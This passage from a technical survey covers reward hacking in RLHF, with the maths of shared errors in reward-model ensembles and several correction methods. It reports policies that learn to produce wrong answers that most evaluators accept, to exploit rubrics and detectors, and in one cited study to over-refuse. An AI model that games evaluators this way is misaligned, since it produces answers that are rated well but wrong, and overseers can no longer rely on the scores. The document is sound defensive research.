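Showing the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the problems worked better than adding three evaluators. In runs where the policy again judged itself, Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems, and accuracy declined only slightly. When they gave it the answers to 10%, accuracy stayed stable.

Evaluators can also share an error because they follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each answer against a rubric. They compared the decisions of two such checkers with those of a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The weaker checker wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes,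 such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. This doesn't prove that they erred on the same answers, and the similarity may partly reflect that both checkers came from OpenAI.

Even when the policy was trained with the stronger checker, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model's. The trained policy had become more thorough but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning the right things. Adding models from more companies to a panel can't fix this if they all apply the same incomplete rubric.

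*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends judging a panel of evaluators by task quality and by whether exploits that work on one evaluator also work on others. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the policy had learned to produce wrong answers that most of the evaluators accepted, so their agreement did not indicate safety.

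## Why disagreement and uncertainty estimates miss shared errors

The members of a real reward ensemble usually share some errors but not all. A short calculation shows how much protection remains and why it can't be determined from the members' scores.

### The shared part and the individual part

Let J reward models score an output y, and write model j's score as

r̂ⱼ(y) = r(y) + c(y) + uⱼ(y)

Here r is the true reward, c is the part of the error that all the models share, and uⱼ is model j's individual part. Suppose that each part averages zero over the base policy's outputs, that the parts vary independently, and that every uⱼ has the same variance. Averaging J independent quantities divides their variance by J. But c is the same in every score, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

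variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Now measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean from each score removes both r and c, so only the individual parts remain:

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement therefore measures only the errors that averaging already reduces. Take two ensembles of five models. In the first, the shared part of the error has variance 1 and each model's individual part has variance 0.04. The average disagreement is 0.032, but the error of the mean score has variance 1.008. The second ensemble swaps the two variances, so its disagreement is 0.8 and its error variance is 0.24. A developer who picked the ensemble with less disagreement would get about four times the error variance.

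A shared error does no harm if it is equal for all responses to a prompt, because comparing the responses cancels it. *Wrong Together* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using language models that simulate human users.

The models shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same for every country. If this constant part cancels when two countries are compared, the shared portion of the remaining error falls to about a third. Disagreement between the models distinguished invalid estimates of such differences from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but it worked less well for absolute levels. In best-of-n sampling, the dangerous errors are shared errors that vary between responses to the same prompt, such as extra credit for length.

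### The effective number of models

Let σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) be the error variance of a single model. The correlation between two models' errors is then ρ = Var(c)/σ², and the variance of the mean score's error becomes

σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent models. Survey researchers have long used this formula, which Leslie Kish popularized in 1965, for groups of respondents who tend to answer alike. The table shows an example with ρ = 0.6 and σ² = 1.

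| Number of models | Variance of the mean score's error | Average disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.396 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |

When the correlation ρ between models' errors is 0.6, five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that above 1/ρ, or about 1.67. Halving the correlation to 0.3 would help more than adding models, since five would then be equivalent to about 2.27 independent ones.

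Afrin and Shihab prove the formula for any set of models with equal error variances, where ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Weighting the models unequally can reduce the individual errors further, but if the weights add up to one, a fully shared error remains at full size in the combined score.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

The obvious remedy would be to estimate c from the scores and subtract it. Afrin and Shihab proved in August 2026 that this is impossible without further information. Choose any function h(y) that averages zero over the base policy's outputs. Replace the true reward r with r + h, and the shared error c with c − h. Each model's score is then

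(r + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = r + c + uⱼ

which is what it was before. The mean, the minimum, the disagreement and every other quantity that someone could compute from the scores are also unchanged. The scores therefore fit both versions equally well, although the true reward differs between them.

Suppose five reward models all add 0.1 points for every extra 100 characters. People may value longer answers by that amount, or length may be worthless and all five models share an error. More models or more scored answers can't show which is true if the new scores follow the same pattern.

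To find a shared error, researchers need either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors are structured. CARE, a 2026 method, makes such an assumption by modelling quality and shared influences as separate hidden variables. It was one of the combining rules that did no better than the plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's experiment on school mathematics problems.

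### How best-of-n exploits the shared part

The output that wins best-of-n may have a high mean score because it is good or because the ensemble overrates it. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the average overrating of the winner. They assume that the mean score's error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter v, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than they would be in a normal distribution with variance v. For any t > 0, the largest of n such errors is on average at most (log n)/t + tv/2. Choosing t = √(2 log n / v) makes this as small as possible and gives

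average overrating of the selected output ≤ √(2v log n)

This leaves out any error that is the same for every output to the prompt, since it doesn't affect which one is selected. On average, the selected output's true reward is at most twice this limit below that of the best of the n outputs.

If the errors are normally distributed, v equals σ²/J_eff. With σ² = 1 and n = 32, the limit is 2.63 for a single model, 2.17 for five models with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.18 for five independent models. Adding more models with a correlation of 0.6 would lower the limit only to 2.04. With the five correlated models, the limit reaches 2.63 when there are about 160 outputs to choose from instead of 32, and adding more such models could raise that number only to about 320.

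The limit grows much more slowly with n than Huang and colleagues' worst case, which grew in proportion to √n, because the sub-Gaussian assumption rules out very large errors on rare outputs. The limit is also loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the overrating never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the lost reward never exceeded 12% of its limit.

A policy changes the population of outputs as it learns. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits whatever the search has already found. They say this condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble.

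### Measuring shared error in real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured the effective number for four public reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used the ensemble to pick the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models, and measured quality with a separate Llama-based reward model. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

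| Language model | Overrating, one model | Overrating, four models | Quality lost, one model | Quality lost, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The ensemble reduced overrating by a third to almost a half, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10% to 16%. An ensemble can thus score the winning response more accurately without choosing a much better one. Some of the difference may come from the choice of models, since the researchers tested only one set of four.

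The estimate of 1.5 depends on the Llama model, which also makes errors. If it scores a response one point too low, all four reward models appear to score that response one point too high, so its mistake looks like an error they share. Afrin and Shihab simulated this with four models worth 1.6 independent ones. When they added independent noise to the quality measure, with the same variance as each model's error, the measured variance of the mean score's error rose from 0.62 to 1.63. By the formula, the four models would then appear to be worth only 1.23 independent models. The bias can also go the other way, because an error that the Llama model shares with the ensemble disappears from the measurement.

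Researchers could remove the noise by using two quality measures with independent errors. They would calculate each model's error against both measures, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the measures' own mistakes cancel out. But suitable measures are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the reward models must measure quality poorly on those open-ended prompts.

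Mathematics problems have known answers, so the researchers could use these answers as one of the measures. They used 80 pairs of solutions to try to turn the result into a formal guarantee. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the guarantee was not useful. They calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

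### How much language-model judges depend on one another

More measurements exist for panels of language models acting as judges. These panels evaluate fixed examples rather than the outputs of a policy trained to exploit them, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority of 100 human labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6.

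All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost always have been right. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of this gap.

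*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied a task closer to reward modelling, in which judges choose the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models two prompts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a larger panel of 32 models on three language-inference datasets. The table's correlations for that panel are derived from its effective size.

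| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families, language inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each, response preferences | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Three frontier models from different developers, response preferences | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models, response preferences | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |
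| Large panel, language inference | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 1.97 to 2.23 |

The three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on about 92% of the pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Frontier judges from different developers shared about as much error as those from the same developer. Frontier and open-weight judges shared very little error, with an average correlation of 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the largest effective number. However, that panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, so independence doesn't automatically make up for weak judges.

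Changing only the training seed did little to diversify the judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges with different seeds and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed make weak ensembles.

The average correlation also does not show which judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. The effective number also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues found that the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item when they compared the panel's distribution of answers with the human one, and to 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied the judges'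 errors were. Varied errors need not cancel, because averaging removes only the part of the errors that differs between judges.

### Errors that more data would not remove

Developers can also lower the reward for outputs the reward model is uncertain about. Whether this works depends on where the error comes from. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the labels, as when raters are evenly split between two good summaries, and it remains no matter how many comparisons researchers collect.

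A reward model can show little disagreement or uncertainty and still be wrong. In the earlier sycophancy example, raters preferred an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, which gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.41. The standard error of that estimate is about 2.04/√n after n comparisons. Suppose a developer subtracts two standard errors from the advantage as a precaution. With 100 comparisons, this removes the whole advantage, but with 10,000 it leaves 0.36. The extra data reduced uncertainty about what raters prefer, which weakened the protection against a preference the developer doesn't want to reinforce.

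Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries, and the resulting model learned to copy the opening sentences. The project's researchers thought that raters under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was an easy sign of accuracy. More comparisons from equally hurried raters would have shown the same preference.

Even a small bias in raters' preferences can create a reward gap large enough for a policy to amplify. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a change in raters' condition that moves their preference from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this creates a reward gap of 0.12, the same size as the gap that could have made lists so common in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

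### An early test of ensemble uncertainty

Before researchers had studied ensembles as a defence against overoptimization, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among ensemble members identifies a language reward model's errors. They built ensembles from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network, but each had different random weights in its final layer and was trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

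The first experiment used disagreement within the ensemble to decide which summaries people should compare. If disagreement is highest where the model most lacks information, labels for those comparisons should improve it most. The ensemble selected 4,096 comparisons from about 93,000, but selecting those with the most disagreement gave no significant improvement over selecting at random. Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar method helped in about three quarters of their robot and game tasks.

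To test the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42 members, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. The predicted probabilities were still well calibrated, so choices given a 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time, but calibration does not show which predictions are wrong.

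The researchers suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues later reduced this similarity by pretraining each member separately. The test was also fairly lenient toward disagreement as a way to detect errors, because it counted any bias in the human ratings as correct. The models were small and several years old, and the only task was summarization, so the exact correlation may not apply to current reward models.

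Afrin and Shihab tried a related idea on a newer language model. In each of three pairs of runs, they trained one policy on prompts where the reward models disagreed most and another on random prompts. The first policy scored higher with a separate judge in every pair, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but three pairs are too few to show a reliable benefit.

### One formula for cautious rewards

Developers who do trust the disagreement must still decide how to use it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula that includes several of the usual rules. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the ensemble members with the lowest scores but pays λ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The best choice for the adversary is an exponential tilt towards low scores, which gives the output a reward of

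−λ · log[(1/J) Σ exp(−r̂ⱼ/λ)]

with the sum running over the J members. When λ is very large, changing the weights is too expensive and the result is the mean. As λ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ equal to β, the weight on the policy's KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune it separately.

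Applied to the three responses from the previous section's example, the formula gives:

| Response | Mean | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Bad answer, one model wrong | 1.20 | 0.43 | −0.78 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Bad answer, all models wrong | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.40 |

Even λ = 10 ranks the good answer above the one that a single model overrates, but no value of λ helps with the answer that all the models overrate. If every member's score rises by the same amount c, a factor of exp(−c/λ) comes out of the sum and the result rises by exactly c. The same is true of the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, so a fully shared error passes through all of them unchanged. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only as informative as the scores that go into it.

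The variance penalty can also be too severe. For the response that one model overrates, it gives a score of −10.9 at λ = 1, although no member scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% of the true value with five members and normally distributed scores.

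*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward when several value estimates disagree or when simulated human annotators do. The paper explicitly states the assumption behind such penalties, which is that the average size of the reward's error is bounded by a function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. In small grid worlds, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. But the assumption fails if all the estimates and annotators favour the same spurious feature, because both kinds of disagreement are then low while the error is large.

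### Detecting unfamiliar outputs

A detector can check whether an output resembles those it was trained on, rather than whether reward models disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique used in reinforcement learning to encourage exploration. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses. Its predictions should be accurate for familiar responses and poor for unusual ones. Exploration methods add a bonus for high prediction error, but Yu and colleagues subtract the error from the reward.

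The training responses came from the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2, run on the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The evaluation used best-of-n with up to 512 responses on three tests. The detector's training data included no problems from the second or third test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward minus prediction error, n = 512 | Prediction error alone, n = 512 |
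|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and did better than the reward model at its best n. But the last column suggests that much of the gain came from picking typical responses, regardless of their reward scores. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. Familiarity was therefore a better guide than this reward model under strong selection, but the results don't show that the detector can identify which of the reward model's scores are wrong.

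The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, although the solution left out the required format for the final answer. With the detector's penalty, it fell to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. The detector probably penalized the wrong solution because the missing format made it unusual, so it might have missed a wrong solution in the right format.

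When the small network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the main method. Larger predictors halved the prediction error on the training features but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well, which made those responses harder to detect.

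These experiments used best-of-n, in which the language model never learns from the penalty. In reinforcement learning, a policy could learn to produce outputs on which a fixed detector happens to have a low prediction error. The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments seem to have exploited a frozen classifier in a similar way. It is unknown whether the method would still work under such training.

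### Which errors each method can catch

Disagreement and novelty detection respond to different properties of an output, so each can catch some errors that the other misses.

| Overrated output | Disagreement | Novelty detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, and only some models overrate it | Can flag it | Can flag it |
| Unfamiliar, and all models overrate it | Misses it | Can flag it |
| Familiar, and only some models overrate it | Can flag it | Misses it |
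| Familiar, and all models overrate it | Misses it | Misses it |

The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head could be an example of the second row. If five reward networks all learned to favour a low signed distance, they would all give the movement a high score, but a detector trained on the recorded attempts could flag it as unusual. The detector could also flag a new and better way of feeding, because it measures only how unfamiliar a movement is. A strong novelty penalty can therefore suppress rare good outputs along with rare errors.

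Bulleted lists, agreement with the user and the wrong drawer belong in the last row when all the reward models favour them. A detector trained on the base policy's outputs learns to treat that policy's common mistakes as normal. In the drawer task, the simulator's record of which drawer had moved exposed the error because that record came from outside the reward models.

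## Correcting the reward, and how optimization moves to other features

Once developers have found a spurious feature, they can try to remove it from the reward. Robotics researchers re-rendered camera images, which removed most of the reward for opening the wrong drawer. They also deleted irrelevant inputs, but this didn't help the feeding robot because its error involved a relevant input. Written answers can't be re-rendered, so researchers working on language models adjust the score or the data it is learned from.

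### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty whenever the feature appears. Shapira and colleagues calculated how large the penalty must be to stop optimization from making a policy more sycophantic. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, let A(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, they looked for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tilted policy. It is the exponential tilt for the corrected reward

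r̂(y) − λ · A(y), where λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

As in the covariance rule, m₁ is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over the others. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−λ/β), which equals m₀/m₁. This makes the two averages equal, so the share of agreeing answers stays the same as in the base policy. The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing answers by the same amount, so their ranking among themselves doesn't change.

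In the earlier example where every agreeing answer scored 0.41 above every correcting one, the right penalty λ is 0.41 at any optimization pressure. This penalty keeps agreement at 20%, when it would otherwise reach 94% at 1/β = 10. In the example where a tenth of the agreeing answers were dangerous and scored very low, the right penalty rises with the pressure, from 0.30 at β = 1 to 0.39 at β = 0.1. A developer who looked only at average scores would have set no penalty, because agreeing answers scored slightly lower on average.

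The formula keeps agreement at the base policy's level, so it does not reduce sycophancy that the base policy already had. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, and Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test the penalty but cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-n sampling.

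The developer needs a way to detect agreement, which is hard because agreement is often implicit. The developer also has to know which users are wrong, or the penalty will also fall on answers that agree with users who are right. A policy trained against the detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as the robots with the frozen classifier seem to have done.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

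Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected reward models without retraining them. The researchers averaged h, the reward model's internal summary of a prompt and response, over examples with a feature, such as padded solutions, and over matching examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

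h′ = h − (p · h) p

and computed the score from h′.

They tested five public reward models. To measure length bias, they used school mathematics problems with three solutions each: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer each correct solution to the incorrect one equally often. The oldest model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to prevent a preference for length, had the opposite bias and often ranked a padded correct solution below an incorrect one. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between the two preference rates in both cases.

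The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and removing the uncertainty direction reduced this effect. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together lowered average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the length direction raised best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%.

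The method did not work for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right, so the direction seems to also carry useful information. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour or penalize the writing styles of particular language models, which they class as another bias that removing a single direction can't fix.

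### A length penalty with side effects

Successfully removing one spurious feature from the reward can shift optimization pressure to another, changing other behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this "reward bias substitution" in their paper *Reward Bias Substitution*.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and kept the KL penalty's weight at 0.02.

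| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
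| Correct answers changed when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The penalty shortened responses as intended and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have seen no problem. On open trivia questions, however, the model became less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence on these questions, so the penalty caused the shift. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, showed no clear trend.

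Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models score it low. A length penalty therefore adds to the incentive to drop caveats. This explains the higher confidence better than it explains the lower accuracy. Confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the added calibration error came from the drop in accuracy.

The researchers did not measure whether the scores depended more on confidence after training or whether the model refused more questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty harmed something it did not target than that a reward for confidence caused the harm. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for open-question accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The study covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

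Length penalties may have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who re-tested a similar penalty and found that the policy became overcautious and refused too much, although they did not compare its refusals with those of an unpenalized policy. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy in some settings, though it did not measurably do so here.

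### Why a fixed dataset cannot reveal the shift

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another feature, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known.

Their proof uses three features: length, confidence and true quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. In the base policy's outputs, the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The exponential tilt then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the averages by

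change in confidence = −Cov₀(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −Cov₀(length, quality) / β

If the base policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the first covariance is negative and the correction raises confidence. The table applies the formulas to four base policies at β = 1.

| Cov₀(length, confidence) | Cov₀(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
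|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias relocated, with harm |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the base policy. They share the same fixed dataset, original reward, corrected reward and true reward, so any test that uses only these must give the same result in all four. Adding more kinds of examples to the dataset doesn't help, because the covariances that matter are those among the base policy's outputs.

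Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With the correction, one reward model's best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

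Removing the length direction, as Fein and colleagues did, brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. The selected answers to general instructions improved for four of the models and got worse for the fifth. This comparison may favour the researchers' own method, because several of them wrote both papers and they did not tune the curve-fitting method for each reward model.

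### Testing on the optimized policy

To distinguish the four outcomes, developers have to optimize against the original reward and against the corrected one, with best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the outputs. They need to measure the change in true reward and in each spurious feature other than the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues proved that these measurements are sufficient in their framework. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two base policies of different origins.

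When the test responses come from the base policy, developers can use less compute by reweighting those responses by exp(r̂/β) for each reward to estimate what training would do. This estimate is unreliable if the optimized policy would concentrate on outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

Both versions need an outside measure of quality, and neither can detect a shift to a feature that nobody tracks. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) corrects several features together. This leaves fewer features for the policy to exploit, but developers still have to test the correction on the optimized policy.

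Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. They found that the true reward fell in at least one setting in five of the works, although the evidence for two of these came from their own re-tests. Another 12 reported that the optimized policy improved, but didn't report how a stated list of other spurious features changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward for the optimized policy. None measured confidence in the policy's outputs. Some of these corrections may well have worked, but the published results can't rule out that they moved the bias to other features.

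### Why more comparisons may not remove a spurious weight

Developers can also change the data the reward model learns from. More of the same data may not be enough. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

Take one causal and one spurious feature. In each comparison, let c be the preferred output's advantage over the rejected one in the causal feature, and s its advantage in the spurious feature. As long as the differences in score are small, the fitted weights a (causal) and b (spurious) satisfy

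a · E[c²] + b · E[cs] = 2E[c]

a · E[cs] + b · E[s²] = 2E[s]

where E is an average over all comparisons. Suppose that E[c²] and E[s²] are 1, E[cs] is 0.5 and E[c] is 0.2. The solution depends on E[s], the preferred output's average advantage in the spurious feature.

| E[s] | Causal weight a | Spurious weight b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

More comparisons give more precise estimates of these averages but do not change them, so a nonzero b remains. A nonzero b can come from a direct advantage in the spurious feature or from that feature's correlation with the causal one. When E[s] is 0, the correlation alone makes b negative.

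Moya and colleagues' theorem holds except in special cases, such as E[s] = 0.1. In that case, the preferred output's advantage on the spurious feature is exactly what that feature's correlation with the causal feature would produce. This happens when choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend only on causal features, and the model can represent those features correctly. The earlier robot arm example met these conditions, which is why more data would have reduced its mistaken weight on speed. If a spurious weight remains even with unlimited data, at least one of the conditions fails, for example because raters like the feature for its own sake.

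### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is *tie training*. They add pairs of equally good outputs that differ in spurious features, and choose the "preferred" output in each pair at random. The training loss stays the same.

Random labels still provide a training signal because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. For a 2-point gap between the scores, as in the earlier feeding example, the two possible losses average 1.13, while equal scores always give a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the two scores together. Since the outputs differ only in spurious features, it can do this only by shrinking the spurious weights.

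In the two-feature example with E[s] = 0.2, if the developer adds as many ties as ordinary comparisons, with the same spread in the spurious feature, the spurious weight falls from 0.27 to 0.11. The causal weight rises from 0.27 to 0.34, closer to the 0.40 it would have with no spurious weight. If the outputs in each tie differ twice as much in the spurious feature, the spurious weight falls to 0.04 and the causal weight rises to 0.38.

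The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. On a test that reversed the spurious correlations, a small neural network was right about 25% of the time, whether it was trained on 2,000 or 128,000 comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as lobby size and the number of employees, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The table gives the model's accuracy when that correlation was kept, removed or reversed.

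| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties between options that differed more helped more, although both sets of ties added the same amount of data. But these tests only measured choices between two given options. No policy searched for outputs that a reward trained with ties overrates, so the tests don't show how much ties delay overoptimization.

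Ties can reduce the weight of features that nobody has named, if some tied pairs differ in them. But this depends on judging correctly that the outputs are equally good. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the method, pointed out that even after careful inspection, developers may only be able to tell which outputs look equally good. Such ties could reduce a preference for outputs that look good at a glance, but not a preference for flaws that the inspection misses.

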